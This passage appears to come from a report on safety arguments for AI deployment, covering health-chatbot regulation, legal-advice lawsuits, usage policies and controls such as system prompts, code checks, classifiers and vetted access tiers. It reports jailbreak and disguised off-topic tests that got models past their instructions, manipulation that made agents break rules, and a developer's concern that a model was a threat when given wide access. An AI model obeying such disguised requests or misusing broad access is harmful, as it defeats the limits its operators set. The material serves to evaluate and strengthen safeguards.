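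The weak step in this argument is inferring that a company intends a use because it fails to prevent it. A search engine also answers people who type in their symptoms, but the FDA doesn't treat it as a device on that basis. Even knowing about a use doesn't always establish intent. Under a 2021 amendment described in King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations*, the FDA doesn't regard a company as intending an unapproved use of an approved drug solely because it knows that health care providers prescribe the drug for that use. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* discusses the parallel rule for devices. But OpenAI can't easily rely on this protection, since ChatGPT isn't an approved device and many of the people asking are patients.

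OpenAI's advertising of medical uses may matter more than its knowledge of them. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that an executive told reporters at the July launch that the company's latest models correctly send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that an FDA discussion paper published the following month uses sending a patient to emergency care as an example of directing action, in contrast to giving a risk score. A company that trains for this function, measures it and promotes the results will find it harder to argue that medical use is accidental.

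A consistent disclaimer counts for more in the EU than in the US, unless the advertising contradicts it, because the Medical Device Regulation, like the AI Act, bases a product's intended purpose on the maker's own documents and sales material. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the resulting gap, in which the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for health decisions despite their statements against clinical use, and the models probably don't meet the rules for devices. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK out of its January test, according to Thurrott's *Health in ChatGPT is Rolling Out to All US Users*. People there could still ask the ordinary chatbot health questions.

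### The exemption for decision support

Some medical software isn't a device at all. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* explain:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
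- It supports a health care professional or gives one recommendations.
- It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

A chatbot that explains a blood test to a patient can't meet the last two criteria, because no professional is involved. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote it. The guidance still covers only tools for professionals, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised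 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) interprets FDA rules as classifying any decision-support tool for patients or caregivers as a medical device, whatever its output. The FDA has been more lenient in practice, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the agency's purview. A hospital's software supplier may therefore face closer regulation for a tool whose output doctors check than OpenAI does for a chatbot that patients use alone.

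### Instructions and disclaimers as safeguards

If only specific medical directives count as device output, a company could tell its model not to give any. Weissman and colleagues tested such an instruction on GPT-4 and Llama 3. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation and must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. They then asked for preventive care advice, asked about an emergency such as sepsis or an opioid overdose, and finally wrote as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They repeated this sequence five times for each of five medical specialties, so each model gave 25 replies to each kind of request.

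| Request | GPT-4 replies that broke the rule | Llama 3 replies that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 36% |

The intern's plea was meant as a jailbreak, but a jailbreak was unnecessary. The zero for Llama 3 leaves out four preventive-care replies in which a prohibited recommendation appeared on the screen long enough for a quick reader to see before a refusal replaced it.

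Disobeying the instruction was often helpful. Naloxone is standard first aid for an opioid overdose, and a model that obeyed would have withheld that advice. Weissman and colleagues judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples of Llama 3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis, acute stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. The models date from May 2024, so the percentages don't describe current products, but they show that a developer has to test an instruction before citing it as a limit.

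Disclaimers are an even weaker safeguard if they rarely appear. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 patient questions and 1,500 medical images, submitting each one three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the reply said that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor didn't count.

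| Release year | Replies to questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the fall is uncertain. For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure conflicts with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging the four 2025 models equally reproduces the published figure for questions, but for images it would give about 10%.

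The disclaimers that remained weren't always where they were most needed. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of replies about symptoms and treatment but only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medicines. Sharma and colleagues want one in every medical answer. They used the developers' programming interfaces, however, so their counts leave out any standing notice in an app, and they didn't test whether disclaimers change what people do. The share of answers in which a disclaimer makes a difference is:

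share of answers that carry it × share of readers who act on it

If half of readers acted on disclaimers, putting a disclaimer in 1% of answers would change what happens after one answer in 200. Putting one in every answer would help far more, unless people stopped noticing it. The FDA is considering whether "talk to your doctor" makes information for patients any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*.

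### Health products and the FDA in 2026

OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to adult users in the US on 23 July 2026. They can connect their medical records and Apple Health data, which ChatGPT can then use in any conversation. By default it asks permission each time, but users can switch that off.

OpenAI's claim about emergencies is the kind of evidence a safety argument needs, but a 99% success rate means different things for different errors. Suppose 300 million people each ask one health question a week, and 1% of the questions describe an emergency. If the model handles exactly 99% of each kind correctly:

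| | Sent to emergency care | Not sent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million emergencies | 2.97 million | 30,000 |
| 297 million other questions | 2.97 million | 294.03 million |

Half of the people sent to emergency care wouldn't need it, and 30,000 people a week who did need it wouldn't be told to go. The 1% figure is invented, and the 99% figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluations. Bean and colleagues' trial gives reason to doubt that such results apply to real patients. In the week of the launch, a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. He wants the court to halt the health product until independent evaluators find it safe.

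The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. On 18 August it published a discussion paper that rates risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The FDA recognises that a conversation can begin with information and become more directive. It is also considering whether to assess these devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from clinical use.

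Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds that the FDA's paper doesn't address which functions count as devices. That is the most important question for a general assistant. The FDA's paper places responsibility for evaluation on the maker of the finished device, not the developer of the underlying model, though the developer could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device makers to cite.

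The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not yet policy, and the agency stresses on its page for the paper that it is not even draft guidance. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comment period closed on 19 October after hundreds of submissions. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but Covington warns that this guidance could take months or years.

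### Chatbots as therapists

A speaker at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025 cited research in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models reported using one for mental health. He added that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. In Craven's (2025) account of the meeting, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, panel members seemed shocked by the FDA's questions about regulating such tools. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chatbot that acts like a therapist should be regulated as a medical device.

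The FDA plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices. Meanwhile, it has admitted Limbic to a pilot scheme called TEMPO. Limbic's AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Companies in the scheme don't need authorisation before they start, but they collect data on real patients.

Several US states already regulate the use of AI in mental health care. A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, though professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work. Nevada forbids suppliers to present their AI systems as able to provide professional mental health care. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what their suppliers can do with users' data.

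These laws mainly target products offered as therapy. Illinois exempts public self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and the supplier of a general assistant could argue that this exemption covers its product. If so, the law would restrict only the therapy product, even though a person in crisis could have the same conversation with either. Payne (2026), in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, sees recent state action against "doctor" chatbots as a sign of a growing gap in federal oversight.

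### From information to advice in law and finance

US states forbid people to practise law without a licence, and each state defines practice in its own way. States commonly distinguish between stating what the law is and applying it to someone's particular situation. EU and UK investment rules similarly treat a firm's recommendation as personal if it presents a specific transaction, such as selling a share, as suitable for a particular person or is based on that person's circumstances. The US Investment Advisers Act covers people paid to advise others about securities, but in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court held that it didn't cover the publisher of an impersonal newsletter.

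Suppose a 60-year-old woman has just lost her job. Her employer has offered her a settlement, and she owns shares in the company. She asks an assistant about both.

| What the reply does | Legal question | Money question |
|---|---|---|
| States general information | What is the deadline for challenging a dismissal? | What is an index fund? |
| Describes what people in her position usually consider | What should people check before signing a settlement? | How do people near retirement usually spread their savings? |
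| Applies general rules to her facts | I reported a safety fault a week before they dismissed me. Do I have a claim? | I have $200,000 in my old employer's shares. Is that too much? |
| Recommends a particular step | Should I refuse the offer? | Should I sell, and which fund should I buy? |
| Acts for her | Write the complaint and file it. | Sell $150,000 of the shares and buy the fund. |

The deadline and the definition of an index fund are information. Telling her to refuse the offer, or to sell her shares and buy a particular fund, is advice that a lawyer or investment adviser would normally need a licence to give. Replies that apply general rules to her facts are the hardest to classify. In many states, telling her that she has a valid claim could be legal advice, but telling her that holding $200,000 in one company is risky might not count as recommending a transaction.

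She can get from the top of the table to the bottom in five messages without the assistant's maker doing anything different. She may not even need to supply her facts, because an assistant that already has access to someone's medication records can give a personal answer to a general question about vitamins. Personalisation therefore makes a product more useful but also moves its answers closer to regulated advice.

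### The Nippon Life case

A US insurer, Nippon Life, has sued OpenAI over legal help that ChatGPT gave to a former claimant, Graciela Dela Torre. She had settled a disability claim, and her lawyers told her the settlement was final. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether they were gaslighting her. ChatGPT replied that they were. She dismissed the lawyers and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case herself.

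Nippon's complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements, followed by a new lawsuit, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. It also wants an injunction to stop ChatGPT from giving individuals legal advice.

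OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a 'person'" but a tool that predicts words (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026). This may be a good answer to a charge of practising law without a licence, since licensing rules were written for people, but it does not show whether the advice was safe.

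Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product liability and that the licensing claim addresses the wrong question. Nippon's claims of interference with the settlement and abuse of the courts depend on whether OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone other than the user. A judge could rule on them without deciding that software can practise law. Legal advice is often used against an opponent, so a safety argument that counts only harm to users would miss the insurer's costs.

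### What providers' terms forbid

OpenAI's usage policy forbids tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. Under Anthropic's September 2025 policy, a business that uses Claude to advise consumers on subjects such as health, law or finance must have a qualified professional review the advice before it reaches them, and must disclose that it uses AI. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health, law and finance. It also prohibits making automated decisions in such fields without human supervision if they seriously affect people's rights.

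These clauses suit a company that builds a legal or medical service on someone else's model. They fit badly when a member of the public asks the developer's own chatbot, because then only the chatbot is giving advice. If a patient asks ChatGPT whether to stop taking a medicine, it is unclear whether her question or ChatGPT's answer breaks OpenAI's rule. "Appropriate involvement" is also vague. It could mean that a doctor reads the answer first, or only that the patient has an appointment next month.

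Stanford Law School calls such a clause a disclaimer because it shifts blame without enforcing anything. That description is a little harsh when the clause applies to business customers, who can lose access if they break it. The description is accurate for the public unless the developer also changes what the chatbot does.

### When a new purpose makes a system high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two main cases. The first is when the system is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or helps keep such a product safe. This covers most diagnostic software. The second is when the system's intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes scoring people's credit, pricing their life or health insurance, and helping judges research and interpret the law.

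The AI Act's list of high-risk uses mostly leaves out advice to consumers. It includes assistants that help a bank decide who gets a loan or help a judge interpret a statute, but generally not those that tell a customer which loan to choose or a tenant what the statute means. Other laws may still apply to this advice, and a company can't conclude that its assistant is safe for legal or financial advice just because the AI Act doesn't class it as high-risk.

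Article 25, the rule behind the earlier example of screening CVs with Copilot, can also apply in medicine. If a clinic advertises a general assistant as a tool for diagnosing patients, the clinic could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. A patient at home who asks the same assistant about a rash doesn't trigger this rule, because the Act's duties for users don't apply to personal, non-professional activity.

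The original provider normally has to give the new provider information and technical help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that prohibits medical use may therefore have no duty to share safety information with a clinic that uses the system for medical purposes anyway.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for purposes listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until those dates, a European safety argument for these uses can't assume that anyone has completed the Act's high-risk checks.

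### People who have no professional to ask

OpenAI's main defence of health chatbots is that many people can't get good or timely care, and that doctors' appointments in the US last less than 15 minutes on average. Legal help is also hard to get. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds US legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Their realistic alternative to asking a chatbot is to search the web or go without advice.

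Evidence that chatbots meet this need is much weaker than evidence that the need exists. OpenAI quotes a user with several overlapping conditions who used ChatGPT to organise his medical history and explain it to a physical therapist. The benefit is plausible, but companies choose which testimonials to publish. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people given a chatbot chose the right response no more often than people without one.

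The best evidence of benefit comes from a product designed for treatment. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used it for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Symptoms improved more among those who used it. However, staff monitored the conversations and a waiting list is a weak comparison, so the result doesn't transfer to an unmonitored general assistant.

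### Forbid it, supervise it or assure it

Forbidding regulated advice is the simplest rule to write. Nippon's proposed injunction would do this for law. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a non-profit that ranks health technology hazards, put misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its 2026 list, which gives some support for a similar ban in medicine. But the assistant would have to distinguish advice from information in the middle of a conversation, and a ban would remove useful help from people who have no alternative. A ban makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as filing a lawsuit, placing a large trade or changing a prescription.

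Requiring a professional to check the assistant's answers works well where one is already present, as in a hospital, but it can't work for the public as a whole. Checking one answer a week for each of ChatGPT's 300 million health users, at two minutes per answer, would take 10 million hours a week, or 250,000 doctors working full-time.

The remaining option is to accept the use and produce evidence for it. The developer would include common health questions in its scope statement, test the assistant on them with ordinary people, and report the results. For questions such as whether to see a doctor today, this seems better than ignoring the hundreds of millions of people who ask them. The assistant could still leave doses and diagnoses to professionals, provided that someone has checked that it does.

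US law gives developers a reason to leave medical advice out of a scope statement, even when they know people use the product for it. Including it is evidence of intended use, which may make the product an unauthorised medical device. A developer that excludes it keeps the same users and has a better legal defence. Weissman and colleagues suggest authorising general decision support without tying it to a single condition, or assessing the company instead of each device. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to judge the safety of something so broad. The FDA is considering a related approach, in which it would accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

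## Enforcing the boundary with policies, vetting and access tiers

A company can prohibit a use without preventing it. The office assistant's terms may forbid customers from using it to rank job applicants, but a manager can still paste in ten CVs and ask for the best three. If the safety argument relies on the ban, it needs evidence that few people try this or that something stops those who do. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) points out the same gap in governance standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which are relevant to AI agents but don't by themselves give engineers a control that works while the agent is running.

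Safety engineers have long ranked controls by how little they depend on people behaving well. Removing a hazard ranks above putting a guard around it, and a guard ranks above a warning sign. University of York's *New white paper* (2024) asks whether the popular idea of AI "guardrails" is too simple, and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls. Applied to the office assistant, the ranking gives roughly this order, weakest first:

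| Control | Example | What it depends on | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Customers agree not to rank applicants | People keeping the agreement | How often people break it, and how often someone catches them |
| Instructions to the model | The system prompt tells the model to decline | The model obeying, even when a user disguises the request | Tests with plain and disguised requests |
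| Classifiers | A separate program blocks requests that look like ranking | The program recognising the request | Rates of misses and false alarms |
| Account checks | Only approved customers' staff can sign in | The person typing being the person checked | Attempts to get in with false details |
| Technical limits | The assistant has no connection to the recruitment system | Engineers setting the permissions correctly | Attempts to reach that system |

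The order is only rough because the controls stop different things. The manager cannot connect the assistant to the recruitment system by wording a prompt cleverly, but can still paste in the CVs.

### How terms reach the end user

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including the end users of products that other companies build on them, many of whom will never have read it. In the hospital example, the terms have to pass from the developer to the software company, then to the hospital, then to the nurse. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the software company and its users to comply with the policy. But a contract normally binds only those who agree to it, so the software company needs matching terms with each hospital, and the hospital needs rules for its staff. If either leaves out a restriction, the nurse may never hear of it.

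The commercial terms give the software company reasons to supervise its users. The company is responsible for all activity under its account and must defend Anthropic against legal claims over its users' breaches. Anthropic may also ask for information to verify who the company is and how it uses the service, and may suspend the company's access if a single user breaks the policy. A suspension over one nurse's misuse could disable the tool in every hospital, so the safety argument should cover what the wards do without it.

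A developer may see little of what end users do. Under terms for Google's Vertex cloud platform, Anthropic (2024) received data such as the volume of a customer's use, but not the content. The customer had to make "reasonable efforts" to keep its own users within the policy. A developer in this position could notice that a hospital tool's traffic had doubled, but not that the extra requests were about job applicants. The safety argument should name whoever in the chain can see what the requests are about.

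### What the enforcement figures show

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. The table combines data from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025 and 2026) with the figures Anthropic gave for late 2025.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
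| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The cause could be more misuse, more users, better detection, or someone opening accounts in bulk. Anthropic gives neither the total number of accounts nor the reasons for the bans, which can include using the service from an unsupported country. The figures are evidence that Anthropic enforces its terms, but they don't measure how often people break any particular rule.

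The rise in successful appeals suggests that mistaken bans became more common, at least among people who appealed. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in early 2026. If the other bans were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts lost access by mistake. The true number may be much lower, because people who know they broke the rules are probably less likely to appeal.

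For a safety argument, the most important missing figure is the number of breaches that nobody caught. If a company catches a share d of all breaches, then:

Missed breaches = caught breaches × (1 − d) / d

Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts for ranking job applicants. It has missed about 1,100 if it catches 90% of the accounts that do this, and 990,000 if it catches 1%. The published count would be the same in both cases. To estimate its detection rate, d, the company could have testers attempt the forbidden use from ordinary accounts and record what share of those accounts it catches.

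Anthropic's child-safety figures are more informative because they separate detection methods. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in early 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that detects new ones. The breakdown shows how much Anthropic relies on each method, but not what both missed.

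### Telling a model to stick to one job

Integrators often limit a model by describing its job in the system prompt. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one that schedules medical appointments and one that answers bank customers' questions. Each prompt listed what the assistant should do and what it must refuse, with example replies and rules for resisting manipulation.

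Lei and colleagues then gave every assistant three kinds of question. The first kind belonged to the assistant's job. The second was plainly off topic and came from a public set of factual multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics. For the third, a language model rewrote the off-topic questions to look like part of the job while asking for the same information. The full set has 3,351 off-topic questions in each of three languages.

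The 12 open-weight models in the main comparison (models whose files anyone can download) refused on average about 70% of the plain off-topic questions in English, but only 26% of the disguised ones. Some closed models did much better:

| Model | Accepted questions about its job | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
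| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. It can look reassuring even when one rate is poor. GPT-5 scored 89 despite answering more than a third of the disguised questions, so a safety argument should include the separate rates.

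An assistant that had answered one off-topic question was also more likely to answer another. Lei and colleagues took disguised questions that had already got past a human-resources assistant and followed each with another off-topic question. With Llama 3.3, refusals of disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%. An integrator could start a fresh conversation whenever it detects a breach, though this doesn't help with breaches it misses.

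They also tried adding an instruction after each user message, either to go back to the system prompt or to reduce the question to its simplest form before answering. The first instruction raised Llama 3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of proper ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it raised refusals from 37% to 94% but cut acceptance of proper questions from 97% to 57%. A small Mistral model given the same instruction in Hindi accepted only 19% of proper questions, down from 67%. Either instruction improved GPT-5's refusals by about 10 points, with almost no drop in acceptance of proper questions. An integrator therefore can't assume that a result from one model or language will hold for another.

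These are 2025 models, and the off-topic questions were harmless. Lei and colleagues treat answering them as a sign that the model has lost control of its boundary. That is plausible, but a model might answer an algebra question and still refuse to set a drug dose. It might also refuse algebra but fail to refuse a dose question close to its real job, which is the mistake the hospital cares about.

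### Rules in the software around the model

Some limits can be enforced without the model's judgement. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied checks written in ordinary code and placed between an agent and its tools. When an airline agent tries to cancel a ticket, for example, the code first checks that the ticket belongs to the customer asking. The customer can't change the result by persuading the agent.

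Hong and colleagues examined the written rules for three single-purpose agents: an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules they judged relevant (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks. It couldn't enforce rules about tone, rules against inventing facts, or rules that need interpretation, such as offering compensation only to customers who explicitly ask for it. An integrator could replace that last rule with a cruder one that code can enforce, such as blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would also block it for a customer who writes "pay me back for the delay".

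They then ran the agents with and without the checks. In both cases the system prompt contained the rules.

| Agent | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without the checks | Tasks completed without the checks | Tasks completed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

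When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical records agent, it broke a rule in 62% of runs. With the checks on, no agent broke a rule in any run, but this was guaranteed because the same code defined violations and blocked them. The result doesn't show that the rules cover every dangerous action. The completion rates are more useful. The strict checks didn't stop the agents from finishing their work, contrary to what many engineers expect, although the airline differences were too small to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped the agents try again in a permitted way.

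A check also depends on the information it receives. For some tools in this experiment, the agent supplied the user's identity. An integrator should take that identity from the login instead, because a deceived agent could supply the ticket owner's name.

General assistants gain less from this approach. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, only five had checkable rules that applied across all tasks, and all five were for single-purpose agents. Engineers can list a booking agent's permitted actions in advance, which is a practical reason to sell several narrow products instead of one broad one.

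Policies can also require technical limits. For hardware that could injure someone, Anthropic requires customers to enforce limits, such as on speed, force or dose, through the equipment itself or a controller that works independently of the model. This is the right kind of control, but the requirement is still a contract term, so someone has to check that the customer has put the limits in place.

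### Classifiers and bans together

Anthropic warns in its usage policy that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean that the user broke the rules. When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is for a forbidden purpose, and a classifier blocks 95% of those but also 0.5% of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it blocks 95 forbidden ones and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are forbidden.

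A classifier is much more effective if the company also limits how often someone can try. If it misses 5% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, a person who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one request through. If the company closes the account after three blocks, the chance falls to 14%. But if the person can open five accounts, it rises to 54%. The classifier's effectiveness therefore depends partly on how hard it is to get a new account.

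An automatic ban after three blocks would be unfair to heavy users. At the same false-alarm rate, an honest biologist who makes 100 requests a day would reach three blocks in about six days. A person should review each case before the company closes the account, especially if a laboratory depends on it.

### What customer checks establish

A company can check a customer's identity, organisation, purpose and location before giving them wider access. Age checks, described earlier, are one kind of identity check.

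| Check | Typical evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Document and photograph | Who opened the account | Who is using it today, and what they want |
| Organisation | Company register, ownership records | That the organisation exists and who owns it | What its staff do with the model |
| Purpose | Project description, permission from the owner of a system under test | That the stated work is plausible | Whether the work stays the same |
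| Location | Network and billing address | Where the customer appears to be | Who controls the customer |

Checking a user's purpose matters most for a scope statement, but purpose also has the weakest evidence, because an expert can describe dangerous work as ordinary research. Some purposes are easier to verify than others. Anthropic allows security testing with the permission of the system's owner, so a reviewer can ask to see that permission and phone the owner. A biologist who says she is working on a vaccine may have no equivalent document. Customers can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

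Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reports that firms from countries the company doesn't serve, including China, were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Better location checks wouldn't have fixed this, because each subsidiary's address could be genuine. According to Plushcap's summary of the same name, Anthropic responded by excluding any company more than 50% owned by entities from those regions, wherever it operates. This adds an ownership check to the location check, but it would still admit a company whose owner holds 49% and controls it through voting rights. Ownership is therefore better evidence of control than an address, but it isn't conclusive.

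### One model, two tiers

An access tier is a level of access with its own customers, capabilities and safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the public and vetted tiers of one model. Fable 5.1 blocks some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science, according to TechSpot. Mythos 5.1 has safeguards designed to support such work, according to Anthropic in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Only certain US organisations could get Mythos 5.1 at its release in September, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

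The two tiers can share evidence about what the model can do with its safeguards off, but the rest of the argument differs.

| | Public tier | Vetted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about users | Some are attackers | Almost none are |
| Main protection | Safeguards that apply to everyone | Vetting and account security, with fewer blocks |
| Tests it needs | Skilled attempts to get past the safeguards | Attempts to obtain access dishonestly, and checks on who uses the accounts |
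| If the protection fails | Someone gets an answer that should have been blocked | An outsider has the less restricted model until somebody notices |

A safety argument can't treat the vetted tier as low-risk just because it is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million people use the public tier, one in 10,000 tries to get dangerous help, and the safeguards stop 99.9% of those attempts. Of the 2,000 people who try, two succeed. Suppose also that 20,000 people use the vetted tier, one in 20,000 tries, and no safeguards stop that person. A vetted user is then 500 times as likely as a public user to get dangerous help, even though vetted users are half as likely to try. The vetted tier accounts for a third of all successes, with only a thousandth as many users as the public tier.

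Vetting also doesn't constrain the model's own behaviour. *Behold Mythos!* reports Anthropic's concern that the earlier Mythos 5 was a threat in systems that gave it extensive access to sensitive assets. A security company that passes every check may be the kind of customer that gives the model such access. However trustworthy the company's staff are, the safety argument for its deployment needs the same technical limits as one for an agent with payment rights.

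OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way, limiting its full cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers. If the testers' version runs without the cyber classifiers, anyone arguing that this tier is safe has to start from the 29% rate of simulated supply-chain attacks described earlier and explain what else would stop such an attack.

### How access spreads beyond the people checked

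Vetting covers only the people who were checked, but access tends to spread to others. Each kind of spread leaves a sign, but that sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Failure | Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several people share one account | Activity from distant places at the same time | One person's automated jobs run in several data centres |
| A customer resells access | Far more use than its business would need, on unrelated subjects | It is a translation agency |
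| A vetted customer lets in people nobody has vetted | It can't match requests to named staff | It keeps poor records |
| A banned user returns | A new account has the same payment details as the banned one | Two relatives share a card |

The third failure needn't involve any dishonesty. A security company with 40 vetted analysts might build the model into a product with 4,000 users, and the vetting would then cover about 1% of the people with access. The developer could prevent this by requiring a separate login for each named person and treating any product built on the vetted tier as a new use that needs approval.

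Anthropic's terms forbid unapproved resale, and its consumer terms make the account holder responsible for everything done under the account (Anthropic). These terms make clear whose access to cut off, but they don't establish who typed a request. A safety argument that assumes trained users therefore still needs evidence about who is using the system.

### Why open-weight licences carry less weight

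When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The licence may contain the same prohibitions as a hosted service's usage policy, but the developer loses most of its means of enforcing them. It can't see requests, close an account or ensure that a classifier stays on. A skilled user can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. If the developer later finds a dangerous weakness, it can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working.

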